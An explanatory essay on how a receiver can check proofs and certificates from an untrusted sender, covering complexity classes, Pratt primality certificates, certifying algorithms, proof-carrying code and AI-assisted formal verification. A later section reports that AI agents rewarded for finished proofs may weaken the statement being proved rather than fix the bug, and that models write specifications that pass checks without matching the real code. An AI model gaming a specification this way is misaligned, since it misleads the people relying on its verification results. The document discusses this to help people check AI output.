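# Certificates and proofs from an untrusted sender: how a receiver can check reasoning without trusting its source

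## What it means to check a message instead of trusting its sender

In computer science, a certificate is data that accompanies a claim and lets the receiver confirm the claim by a fixed procedure, without knowing where the data came from. Mathematicians have worked in roughly this way for centuries, since a competent reader can check a proof line by line without trusting its author. In the 1980s, complexity theorists, who study how much work computations need, defined this practice exactly. The subject has recently become more practical because AI systems now give people proofs and arguments that the recipients could not have produced and have no particular reason to trust.

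In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, the number theorist Carl Pomerance (1996) recalls a high-school contest from around 1960 that gave him five minutes to factor 8,051. He spent a couple of minutes looking for a trick, then tried divisors one after another and ran out of time. The trick is that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Anyone who tries the primes in order fails twenty-two times before reaching 83.

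Suppose a stranger sends a note that reads, "8,051 is composite; try 83 and 97." A composite number is a product of two smaller whole numbers. The stranger is the sender and the person reading the note is the receiver; computer scientists call them the prover and the verifier. The claim is that 8,051 is composite, the certificate is the pair of factors, and the checker is the procedure that multiplies them and compares the result with 8,051. If the two numbers match, the receiver knows the claim is true, whether the stranger is a professor or a program that guesses at random.

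The receiver still relies on a trusted base, which is everything that must work as believed for an accepted certificate to mean that the claim is true. For the note, the trusted base is the receiver's arithmetic (or calculator), the definition of "composite", and the fact that 8,051 is the number the receiver wanted to know about. Nobody gets that last item wrong with a four-digit number, but people do check the wrong statement when the claim is a research theorem. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries less about bugs in Lean, a program that checks formally written proofs, than about someone coding the theorem incorrectly, so that Lean verifies a proof of something else.

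The certificate also supports no claim stronger than its own. The multiplication doesn't show that 83 and 97 are prime, and a sender who claims that too needs further certificates, which exist but take more work.

### Completeness and soundness

The checker must confirm that the two whole numbers have the right product and also reject a factor of 1. Otherwise a sender could offer 1 and 8,053 as evidence that 8,053 is composite, when it is prime. With this rule, the checker has the two properties that any such scheme needs. Completeness means that an honest sender can get the checker to accept any true claim. The checker is complete because every composite number has a pair of factors that passes. Soundness means that no sender, whatever its strategy, can get the checker to accept a false claim. The checker is sound because no pair passes for a prime.

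A checker can easily achieve perfect soundness by rejecting every message, or perfect completeness by accepting every message, but neither checker is useful to a receiver.

The general definitions allow a small chance of error. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, wanted a procedure that could prove true theorems but not false ones, with proofs that are easy to check even if they took a long time to find. They let the prover and verifier exchange messages and toss coins. Write |x| for the length of the claim x. For every constant k, two conditions must hold once x is long enough. If x is true and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier must accept with probability at least 1 − |x|⁻ᵏ. If x is false, the verifier may accept with probability at most |x|⁻ᵏ, no matter what machine acts as the prover.

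Gozon and Tian (2026) give a simpler version in *Self-Proving LLMs*, notes from an MIT course that Goldwasser co-teaches. In their version, the honest prover always succeeds with a true claim, and any prover with a false claim succeeds with probability at most δ, the soundness error. For the factor check, δ is zero.

Only the soundness condition accounts for an untrusted prover. It covers every possible prover, including one with unlimited computing power, whereas completeness concerns only a prover who cooperates. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that the verifier need not trust the other machine or even know its program, and has to trust only the randomness of its own coin tosses. The verifier can also reduce the error by repeating the exchange with fresh tosses. If a cheating prover has a one-half chance of passing one round, its chance of passing twenty independent rounds is less than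 one in a million.

Neither condition covers the case where no certificate arrives. If nobody sends factors of some large number, the number may be prime, or nobody may have looked hard enough to find them. A receiver who wants proof that a number is prime has to ask for a certificate of primality.

### Finding and checking

Certificates save the most work when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. The classes P and NP make this precise. P contains the yes-or-no questions that some program can answer in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the question's length n, such as n² or n³ but not 2ⁿ. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a reasonably short certificate that a polynomial-time checker accepts, while no certificate passes when the answer is "no". Every question in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer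 itself, but nobody knows whether every question in NP is also in P.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* illustrates the difference between checking an answer and finding one. In its example, a housing office must pick 100 of 400 students for a dormitory, and the dean has listed pairs who cannot live together. If a colleague proposes 100 names, a clerk can check all 4,950 pairs among them against the list in an afternoon. Trying every possible group of 100 is hopeless, because there are more such groups than atoms in the known universe, but a cleverer method might exist. The P versus NP problem is whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

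P versus NP remains open, despite a remarkable result in 2026. In October OpenAI published an algorithm for k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula built from clauses of at most k variables. For n variables, the algorithm takes time 2^O(n log log n/√log n), ignoring polynomial factors. This refutes a long-standing hypothesis that the time must grow as 2 to some fixed multiple of n. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out that this is still far from polynomial and yields nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman problem. In December, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he advised readers not to expect AI to settle P versus NP soon.

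Factoring needs some caution as an example, because a receiver can use a polynomial-time primality test to decide without help whether a number is composite. The test doesn't reveal the factors, though, and much of cryptography has rested on the belief that nobody can find them quickly. In practice, finding factors can take far longer than checking them. Pomerance describes a plaque that one computing society gave another in 1984, inscribed with the five prime factors of 2²⁵¹ − 1, a 76-digit number. A Cray computer had taken 32 hours to find them, and people had once estimated that conventional machines and search methods would need about 10²⁰ years. A visitor can check on paper that the factors multiply to 2²⁵¹ − 1.

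If P and NP were equal, a computer could in principle find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. AI systems have begun to supply such proofs even though nobody has shown that P equals NP. In 2022 Fortnow considered it a distant dream for an AI system to fill in the details of his informal proofs, but in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) he concedes that models now find the proofs themselves. Like the clerk with the hundred names, people who receive these proofs have to check an answer they did not find.

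### Argument and authority

Most messages come with reasons that fall short of a certificate, so the receiver has to weigh those reasons against what it knows about the speaker. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on reasoning and AI, gives an example in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. Arthur hears bare assertions about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent. He assigns a 90% probability to Barry's statement and 10% to Charles's. Arthur then hears two claims about physics. David gives a detailed, well-referenced explanation for his, while Ernie's argument is full of leaps. Arthur again assigns 90% to David's claim and 10% to Ernie's.

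So far authority and argument look alike. Arthur then asks Barry and Charles for their technical cases. Both cases are equally good, with references that hold up, and Barry loses most of his advantage. When Arthur asks David and Ernie for their credentials, he finds that they are the same, but David keeps all of his advantage.

Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry by a causal chain: truth tends to produce good arguments, and good arguments produce belief in experts. An expert's belief is evidence because it suggests that a good argument exists somewhere. Once the listener has the argument, the belief adds nothing:

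P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument).

Statisticians call this conditional independence, or "screening off". Yudkowsky's example is a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the sidewalk slippery 90% of the time that it runs. If we know only that it is night, the probability that the sidewalk is slippery is 9%. Once we know that the sprinkler is on, the probability is 90%, whether or not we also know that it is night.

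For the factors of 8,051 the equation holds exactly, since a correct product proves the claim whoever sent it. It can fail when the checker has some soundness error, meaning that it sometimes accepts false claims. Suppose the checker accepts 1% of false claims, and a sender makes 10,000 claims, of which only 100 are true. The checker accepts the 100 true claims and about 99 of the 9,900 false ones, so nearly half of what it accepts is wrong. If 9,900 of the claims had been true, it would have accepted only about one false claim. How likely an accepted claim is to be true therefore still depends on the sender. To make that dependence negligible, the error must be much smaller than the smallest plausible fraction of claims that are true.

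With ordinary arguments the equation can fail badly. Yudkowsky says Arthur must understand the technical case; otherwise the arguments only sound impressive, and belief in them still rests on authority. He also grants that a good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and that judging a step may take an intuition built over thirty years. A commenter under GreaterWrong's copy of *Argument Screens Off Authority* adds that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. In the same thread, Yudkowsky says so many observations bear on global warming that a layman who checks the evidence alone will do worse than one who tries to pick the right authority.

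Mathematics comes closest to the ideal, but even there some evidence requires trust in the sender. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, calls a proof transferable if a relevant expert can become convinced just by considering its steps, without knowing how the author found them. Passing the Miller–Rabin primality test does not give a transferable proof that a number n is prime. The test runs a quick calculation on randomly chosen numbers smaller than n, and if n is composite, at least three quarters of those numbers will make it fail. A composite n therefore has less than one chance in a million of passing ten times. A receiver who picks the ten numbers at random has excellent evidence that n is prime, but one who is only told that ten random numbers passed has to trust that the sender did not search for ten that would. M-Phi's *Deductive proofs* (2012) connects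 mathematicians' attitude to proof with the origins of deduction in adversarial dialogue, in which the opponent is by definition untrustworthy.

Working mathematicians are less strict than this suggests. Fortnow starts by assuming that a new proof is wrong, but admits in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) to having given up on fully understanding several famous ones, and to trusting the authors and whoever else has hopefully read them. D'Alessandro's *Transferable and Fixable Proofs* discusses the observation that some acceptable proofs contain nontrivial mistakes, which other experts can fix without much new mathematics. A reader who skips a step relies on the author's competence and honesty as evidence about that step.

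A sender's reputation is an average over many messages. Gozon and Tian compare a language model's benchmark score to a surgical mortality rate of one in a hundred, where the patient mostly wants to know who the one will be. A high score is a fair reason to consult a model, but the user still doesn't know whether a particular answer is wrong.

### Signatures

A digital signature also lets a receiver run a check on a message from a stranger, but a valid signature doesn't show that the message is true. The signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the secret key to compute a short string from the text, and anyone with the public key can test whether the string fits the text. If forgery is as hard as cryptographers believe, a fit means that somebody holding the secret key signed exactly this text. That person can sign the false statement "8,053 is composite",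 and the signature will still pass. By contrast, if an anonymous note gives 83 and 97 as factors of 8,051, the receiver can multiply them and confirm that 8,051 is composite.

A signature certifies that the holder of a certain key signed a certain text, which is a different claim from the text being true. It has its own trusted base, which includes the assumption that the owner kept the key secret. Most of the "certificates" that web browsers check are signed statements that a key belongs to a website. Signatures matter most when no certificate of truth is available. For example, a receiver who must trust a laboratory's report of a measurement has good reason to check that the report came from that laboratory.

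### What a receiver can ask for

Ideally, the receiver can check a complete certificate from end to end. If the certificate is too long for that, the receiver can check a sample of its steps, but a sample can easily miss an error. If one step in a hundred is false and the receiver checks twenty at random, the receiver will miss the false step four times in five. If the sender knows in advance which twenty will be checked, the sender can put the false step elsewhere, and the receiver will miss it every time. Sampling becomes strong only when the sender has to write the proof in a form that makes any error show up in many places.

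A receiver who can reply to the sender can also ask unpredictable questions and check the answers. Because the sender must answer each question without knowing the next, a false claim gets harder to defend with each round.

Sometimes the sender offers a few true statements and takes no questions. Suppose a man selling a car produces the service records for every year except 2023. The buyer can confirm with the garage that each record is genuine. But to conclude anything about 2023, the buyer has to go back to thinking about the seller, including what he probably knows and whether he would have brought that year's record if it had looked like the others.

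## Checking a complete certificate

The car buyer has to guess about 2023 because no check covers that year. A complete certificate has no such gap, and programmers now want one even from software they wrote themselves.

Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher added a planarity test to LEDA, their library of algorithms, in 1991. A graph is a set of points joined by edges, and it is planar if someone can draw it on paper without any edges crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the test had classed as non-planar, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. The algorithm was correct, but the code had a bug that took them some days to find. *Certifying Algorithms* (2010), by McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, recounts how the two decided that a program should justify its answers in a way that its user can easily check.

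A certifying algorithm takes an input x and returns an output y with a certificate w, also called a witness. A separate checker reads x, y and w, and accepts only if w proves that y is correct for x.

For planarity, y is a yes or a no, and each needs its own witness. If the answer is yes, the program lists the edges around each point in the order they would appear in a drawing. The checker traces the regions, or faces, that this ordering produces and counts them, including the outside. For a connected graph with n points and m edges, the ordering fits a crossing-free drawing exactly when the number of faces f satisfies n + f = m + 2. If the answer is no, the program identifies one of two forbidden patterns inside the graph. One consists of five points all joined to each other by edges or by paths that don't meet on the way. This pattern has ten connections, so a crossing-free drawing would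 need seven faces. But each face has at least three connections on its border, and each connection borders at most two faces, so there can be at most six faces.

McConnell and colleagues want the checker to be so simple that somebody can verify it, perhaps with a formal proof, even where nobody could verify the main program. They also want the user to understand why w proves y. A hard theorem by Kuratowski guarantees that every non-planar graph contains one of the two patterns, but a user who has the pattern in hand needs only the short count above to see that the graph is non-planar. The receiver has to understand why the check is sound, but not whether every true answer has a witness, because finding one is up to the sender.

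An accepted witness shows that one answer is correct. The same program may be wrong about the next graph, so the checker has to run every time. A rejected witness doesn't show that the answer is wrong, because a bug may have corrupted only the witness. The paper is mostly about bugs, but a checker that stops wrong answers regardless of their cause also stops deliberately false ones.

Computing a witness along with the answer can take much longer than computing the answer alone. LEDA's first certifying planarity test took quadratic time in the size of the graph, whereas the old test took linear time, and LEDA's developers needed a while to make the new test as fast. In theory, one can make any deterministic program certify its output, in a weak sense, without slowing it down by more than a constant factor. But the construction needs a formal proof that the program is correct, and most programs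 don't have one.

### A certificate that 131 is prime

A prime number has no smaller factors apart from 1, so there is no obvious evidence a sender could supply to show that a number is prime. In 1975 Vaughan Pratt found a short certificate. To show that 131 is prime, the sender supplies the base 2 and the factorisation 130 = 2 × 5 × 13. The receiver confirms the factorisation and checks that 2¹³⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 131. The receiver then divides 130 by each of its prime factors, which gives 65, 26 and 10, and checks that none of 2⁶⁵, 2²⁶ and 2¹⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 131.

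The receiver can find the remainder of 2¹³⁰ on division by 131 without writing out all 40 digits, by taking remainders along the way. 2¹⁰ is 1,024, which leaves 107. Multiplying 107 by 8 and taking the remainder gives 70 for 2¹³. Squaring 70 gives 53 for 2²⁶, and squaring 53 gives 58 for 2⁵². Since 2⁶⁵ is 2⁵² × 2¹³, its remainder is that of 58 × 70, or 4,060, which leaves 130. The square of 130 leaves 1, so 2¹³⁰ also leaves 1.

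To see why this proves that 131 is prime, let k be the smallest positive exponent for which 2ᵏ leaves 1. The remainders repeat every k steps, so k divides 130. If k were smaller than 130, it would divide 65, 26 or 10, and one of those three powers would leave 1. None does, so k is 130. The powers from 2¹ to 2¹³⁰ therefore leave 130 different remainders, which must be all the numbers from 1 to 130. Because 131 is odd, no power of 2 shares a factor with it, and so neither do the remainders. This means no number from 2 to 130 divides 131.

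The argument can fail if one of the listed factors isn't prime. Suppose a sender claims that 85 is prime and offers the base 4 with the factorization 84 = 6 × 14. Dividing 4⁸⁴ by 85 leaves 1, while 4¹⁴ and 4⁶ both leave 16, so every check passes, although 85 = 5 × 17. The smallest positive exponent that leaves 1 is 4, and the checks miss this because 4 divides neither 14 nor 6. If the sender had listed the prime factor 3, the receiver would have tested 4²⁸, found that it leaves 1, and rejected the certificate.

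The certificate for 131 must therefore contain certificates for 5 and 13, and the one for 13 must contain one for 3. The receiver can take 2 as a known prime.

| Prime p | Base | p − 1 | Must leave 1 | Must not leave 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131 | 2 | 2 × 5 × 13 | 2¹³⁰ | 2⁶⁵ → 130, 2²⁶ → 53, 2¹⁰ → 107 |
| 13 | 2 | 2² × 3 | 2¹² | 2⁶ → 12, 2⁴ → 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2² | 2⁴ | 2² → 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2² | 2¹ → 2 |

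The certificate has fewer than log₂ p rows. This follows by induction, because p − 1 is even and so its odd prime factors multiply to at most (p − 1)/2. Each row holds numbers no longer than p, so the total length grows at most roughly as the square of the number of digits in p. A 100-digit prime needs at most 332 rows, which the receiver can check with fewer than a million multiplications, while trial division could take about 10⁵⁰ steps for the same prime.

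Dividing 131 by 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 shows that it is prime with less work than checking a certificate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used this method in a dialogue reported by Bowers and Ludäscher in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*. For 474,397,531, the model wrote a program that tried every divisor up to 21,781 and concluded that the number is prime, but the user had to trust the model and its code. The model then supplied a Pratt certificate, based on 474,397,530 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³. A sceptic could check this certificate with a few lines of their own code. Bowers and Ludäscher say that a simple pocket calculator would be enough, which is optimistic because the products run to eighteen digits. The user then asked why a valid certificate implies primality, and the dialogue ended with a proof in Lean.

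Every prime p has a Pratt certificate, but an honest sender may be unable to find it. The sender has to factor p − 1, which can be much harder than finding out that p is prime. In 1986 Goldwasser and Joe Kilian described elliptic-curve certificates, which senders can find efficiently for almost all primes.

### Proving that there is no solution

McConnell and colleagues report an error in version 4.2 of the mathematics program Mathematica. When asked for the smallest x that satisfies both x = 1 and x = 2, it returned 2. When asked for the largest, it returned infinity. A user can reject the first answer by substituting 2 into x = 1. The correct answer, that there is no solution, needs a different kind of witness. Here, subtracting the first equation from the second gives the contradiction 0 = 1.

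The same idea works for inequalities. For example, x + y ≤ 2, x ≥ 1.5 and y ≥ 1 can't all be true, because adding the last two gives x + y ≥ 2.5. In general, the sender has to state what to multiply each inequality by before adding. For 2x + 3y ≤ 6, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 1, the receiver doubles the second, triples the third and adds them to get 2x + 3y ≥ 7, which contradicts the first. The multipliers are called Farkas multipliers, after the mathematician Gyula Farkas.

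For the general rule, write the whole system as Ax ≤ b, where x is now the list of unknowns, A holds the coefficients and b holds the right-hand sides. A Farkas certificate is a list u of multipliers, none of them negative, such that uᵀA = 0 and uᵀb < 0. If some x satisfied the system, then

0 = uᵀAx ≤ uᵀb < 0,

which is impossible. In the first example the multipliers are 1, 1 and 1, the right-hand sides are 2, −1.5 and −1, and the sum is 0 ≤ −0.5. Farkas proved that every system of linear inequalities without a solution has such multipliers, so the check is complete as well as sound.

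His result covers only real numbers. The condition 0.4 ≤ x ≤ 0.6 has real solutions but no whole-number ones, so Farkas multipliers cannot show that no whole-number solution exists. This is obvious with one variable, but for whole-number problems with many variables, nobody knows a kind of certificate for "no solution" that is always short.

### Claims of absence

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate, and in co-NP if every "no" answer has one. "Is n prime?" belongs to both, because a pair of factors proves "no" and a Pratt certificate proves "yes".

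Some other claims of absence have short certificates. Suppose a sender claims that 8,051 has no factor from 2 to 82. The certificate is the factorization 8,051 = 83 × 97, with proofs that 83 and 97 are prime. Every factor of 8,051 other than 1 is a product of one or both of these primes, so none is smaller than 83.

For many questions, nobody knows how to give a short certificate that something does not exist. Fortnow, on the blog Computational Complexity, imagines a boss at Meta who wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A list of 300 such names is a good certificate, like the hundred names for the dormitory. If there is no such group, the sender could supply a record of the failed search, but the record might be about as long as the search itself. If P equals NP, then NP equals co-NP, because a fast algorithm for any question in NP gives both the "yes" and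 the "no" answers. Most complexity theorists believe that NP and co-NP differ, in which case some true claims of absence have no short certificate.

The length of a proof also depends on what the checker accepts. If n + 1 pigeons occupy n holes, at least two must share a hole. This is easy to see by counting, but Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026) describes the principle as exponentially hard for weak systems of propositional logic. A receiver who uses a very simple checker because it is easier to trust may therefore rule out short proofs of some true claims.

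The claim that a program has no flaws is also a claim of absence, once people agree on what counts as a flaw. A single input that crashes the program proves that it has a flaw. If the input is 64 bits long, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and running them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A sender who reports a million successful tests has tested about one input in 18 trillion. A particular program may still have a short proof that it never crashes, especially if its author planned for one. But no known form of certificate is short for every program without a flaw, so the lack of a certificate is weak evidence of a flaw.

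### How wide the gap is

All of the checks above would work even if answers were easy to find. If someone discovered a fast way to factor numbers, a receiver could still check that 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051 by multiplying them. The gap in difficulty between finding an answer and checking it affects how much a receiver gains from having a sender, and nobody has proved how large that gap is.

P versus NP is open, and the reasons for expecting P ≠ NP are partly informal. Gasarch published a two-year-old list of these reasons in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026). One is that many people have looked for fast algorithms for NP-complete problems, the hardest problems in NP, without finding any. Gasarch calls this worth noting, though not mathematical evidence, and is more impressed that a fast algorithm for one such problem would give fast algorithms for everything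 in NP.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis had also looked safe because people had long failed to find an algorithm that refuted it. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, states that for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables. A stronger version states that for every ε > 0 there is a clause length k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^((1−ε)n). OpenAI's algorithm of October 2026 refuted both. Anthropic gave its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), with an algorithm that also counts the solutions. One of Anthropic's internal models had found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Cook reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an 18-page elementary proof by late November. The existence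 of such a short proof is a reason to give less weight to the argument that many people have tried and failed.

The new algorithm does not make these problems faster to solve in practice. If the constant hidden in its running time of 2^O(n log log n/√log n) were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would still equal n at 65,536 variables and would fall to half of n only at 2²⁵⁶ variables, or about 10⁷⁷. The real thresholds are far higher. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster of the two versions in OpenAI's paper tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. Fortnow predicts on Computational Complexity that no version will ever beat the method that practical SAT solvers already use.

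Other hardness results did lose support. The hypothesis implied that no algorithm could find k mutual friends among n users in time f(k) × n^o(k), for any function f, so trying all groups of k was essentially the best anyone could do. That conclusion no longer has a proof, but it may still be true, as Fortnow notes on Computational Complexity. In December nobody knew a significantly faster way to find the 300 Facebook friends.

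The best algorithms for Subset Sum, which asks whether some of n given numbers add up to a target, still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps, and those for the travelling salesman problem take roughly 2ⁿ. Translating either problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the saving disappears. To get a subexponential algorithm for every problem in NP, someone would have to bring the time for 3-SAT down to 2^(n^o(1)), and Fortnow says the new result doesn't come close to that.

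In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Researchers had regarded the conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent of an n × n table of numbers, which has the same formula as the determinant but with every minus sign turned into a plus. A polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the determinant, but the new proofs show that this is not true of the permanent, at least outside number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0. Anthropic's lower bound on the number of operations is exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)), far below the roughly 2ⁿ that the best known method uses. The result leaves P versus NP open because it limits only algorithms that add and multiply, and an ordinary program can do other things with its input.

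## Stating the claim so that a proof of it is worth having

When a sender claims that 131 is prime, both sides know what the claim means. Claims about programs, or about the world outside mathematics, usually start as sentences in ordinary language. Somebody has to translate such a sentence into a formal statement before a machine can check a proof, and the proof then supports only the formal statement.

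*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a language model's faulty translation of ordinary mathematics into Lean. Researchers gave the model a deliberately false step, "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The correct value is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The model's formal statement looks the same but declares x to be a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. In logic, an "if … then" statement with an impossible condition counts as true, whatever comes after "then". A sender can therefore prove the formal statement in Lean, and could also prove it with 52 in place of 51.

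The checker would be right to accept that proof. It cannot compare the formal statement with what the person meant, so the receiver must. The receiver should do this before the proof arrives, because a sender who picks the statement afterwards can pick one that happens to be provable.

### Who writes the statement, and what goes into it

It is safest for the receiver, or somebody the receiver trusts, to write the statement to be proved. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, point out that an AI agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. Models also get statements wrong without any such incentive. They cite an agent whose graduate-level Lean statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time. Asking a second model to review the statements helps only partly. In another study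 they cite, the models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. A sender can still write the first draft, as long as the receiver can and does read it.

The claim's definitions need as much care as its authorship. For example, if several parts of a program use a queue at once, calling the queue "correct" could mean that it never corrupts memory, that it releases items in the order they arrived, or that no part of the program can block the others. These are different theorems, and a proof of one does not prove the others.

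A proof also depends on its assumptions. The Ethereum Foundation has published an audit of an announced verification of SP1, a system that produces short proofs that programs ran correctly. The people who announced the verification had assumed that their translation of the official description of the RISC-V processor was correct. They had also assumed "memory consistency", which means roughly that a program reads back what it last wrote. A reader who sees only the word "verified" would probably expect the proof to cover memory consistency.

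Sometimes the theorem isn't about the program. In one test that Tolmach and Klaus describe, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the original paper on the algorithm. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across the leading language models, such specifications scored close to 100% on syntax but about 46% on matching the real code.

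Receivers can catch some of these errors with little effort before anyone starts on a proof. If the statement has a condition, they can look for a case that satisfies it, which would have exposed the problem with 3ˣ = 5. They can also check whether a useless program would pass. If the only requirement on a sorting program is that its output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. If the theorem is about a model, they can run the model and the real program on the same random inputs. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Anthropic did this with a verified interpreter for part of Python. On more than 1.7 million random programs, it agreed with the standard interpreter 99.95% of the time, which leaves roughly 850 disagreements. These were known edge cases, but the proof alone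 would not have revealed them.

### Proof-carrying code

Suppose a computer receives a program from a stranger and has to decide whether to run it. A signature doesn't show that the program is safe to run, because trusted people make mistakes and their compilers have bugs. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) proposed that the stranger send a proof along with the program.

The receiver, whom Necula calls the code consumer, first publishes a safety policy. The policy contains rules for which operations are allowed and when. It also contains an interface, which states what will be true when the program starts and what the program must make true before it returns. The sender compiles the program, proves that it obeys the policy, and sends the proof with the machine code. The receiver checks the proof once and can then run the program any number of times at full speed, without further checks.

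Necula's main example is a short routine, written by hand in machine-level code, that adds up the integers in a list. In memory, an empty list is the number 0, and any other list is the address of a cell that holds the first item and the address of the rest. The policy requires the routine to accept a list and return an integer, and it lets the routine read a cell only if the list's address isn't 0.

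The receiver works out what needs proving, to ensure that the proof is about this particular code. Sender and receiver run the same procedure, which goes backwards through the instructions and builds a logical formula called the verification condition. At the final instruction, the formula requires the result to be an integer. For every instruction that reads memory, the procedure adds a requirement that the address be readable. Where the program tests whether the list is empty, the formula splits into two cases. For a loop, the sender must supply an invariant, a statement that holds at the start of every pass. The invariant here is that one storage slot holds a list and another holds an integer.

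Necula's routine tests for an empty list before it reads the first item, so when the sender has to prove that the read is allowed, the formula includes the assumption that the address isn't 0. If the sender deletes the test to save an instruction, the formula loses that assumption and the sender can no longer prove the formula. Most changes an attacker makes to the code or the proof in transit cause the check to fail, and if a changed package still passes, its code is safe too.

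The receiver has to trust the checking procedure and the policy. The policy is harder to get right, but one expert can write it once for all senders. In Necula's example, that expert is the compiler's designer, who knows how lists are laid out in memory.

The policy also limits what an accepted proof establishes. A routine that ignores its list and always returns 0 obeys Necula's policy, because 0 is an integer. The policy is sufficient for a receiver that wants to protect its memory from untrusted code, but a receiver that needs the right total must ask for a proof of a stronger theorem.

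### Proof-carrying output

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from programs to AI systems' answers. A named authority, such as a tax office, publishes a rule φ that a machine can evaluate. The input x consists of signed documents and multiple-choice selections, and the AI system returns an answer y with a proof that φ(x, y) = 1. Avni and colleagues built working versions for tax calculations, autonomous vehicles and the transparency of recommendations.

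Suppose tax is 20% of income above 10,000. For a declared income of 40,000, the system answers 6,000 and proves that this follows from the rule. With a rule this simple, the receiver could calculate the tax directly. A proof becomes useful when thousands of rules interact and it is hard to work out which of them apply.

Before acting on the answer, the user also has to record a commitment on a ledger that allows additions but no deletions. A commitment is a short string that fixes a document's contents without revealing them. This one covers the question, the rules, the answer, the proof, the version of the checker and the time. In an audit, the user reveals the originals, and the auditor confirms that they match the string and that the proof is valid. This prevents the user from substituting a better proof after something goes wrong, or pretending to have relied on a different version of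 the rules.

All of this helps the auditor, who wasn't there when the user made the decision. A user who has already checked the proof learns nothing more about the answer by recording it. If the taxpayer earned 55,000 but declared 40,000, the tax due is 9,000, yet the proof of 6,000 from the declared income is valid, and the ledger preserves it faithfully. If somebody later found the missing income, the taxpayer's signature would help establish who was to blame. Avni and colleagues explicitly leave the authenticity of inputs, the correctness of the rules, and answers in free-form prose to others. That is a lot to leave out, since most of what people ask AI systems for is free-form prose.

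### The bugs around lean-zip

Much of the world's software compresses data with a library called zlib. Ten AI agents wrote a version of it, lean-zip, in Lean, with machine-checked proofs. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it gives back the original.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, reports an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on many random or malformed inputs. The experimenter first removed the theorems and documentation so that signs of verification wouldn't lead the Claude agent doing the work to give up. In 105,823,818 runs, the agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two bugs in the code around it.

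One was in the part that opens ZIP archives. The header of a ZIP file gives the size of the data it contains, and lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without checking the figure against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file with a header that gave a size of several exabytes crashed the program. The ordinary unzip program handles such a file without trouble. Nobody had proved any theorem about this part of lean-zip.

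The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n. But 64-bit numbers wrap round to zero at 2⁶⁴, so a request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes reserves only 23, and whatever the program then reads in can spill over into neighbouring memory. A crafted ZIP file could trigger this as well. The proofs took the runtime for granted, as part of the trusted base. (The runtime is separate from the kernel, the part of Lean that accepts or rejects proofs.)

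A hundred million runs without a memory error is good evidence that verification worked where the agents applied it. But the compression theorem is weaker than it seems. On its own, it would also hold for a "compressor" that returns its input unchanged. It also covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, and an attacker would send a file made another way.

### One theorem out of 239

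In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, produced with the company Theorem. The libraries' developers had never written formal statements about their code. The project took these statements from fuzz harnesses, small test programs that feed random data to a library (Lim, Tu and colleagues, *Pre-QED*, 2026). The maintainers had already written the harnesses for testing, so the AI system that produced the proofs didn't also choose what to prove.

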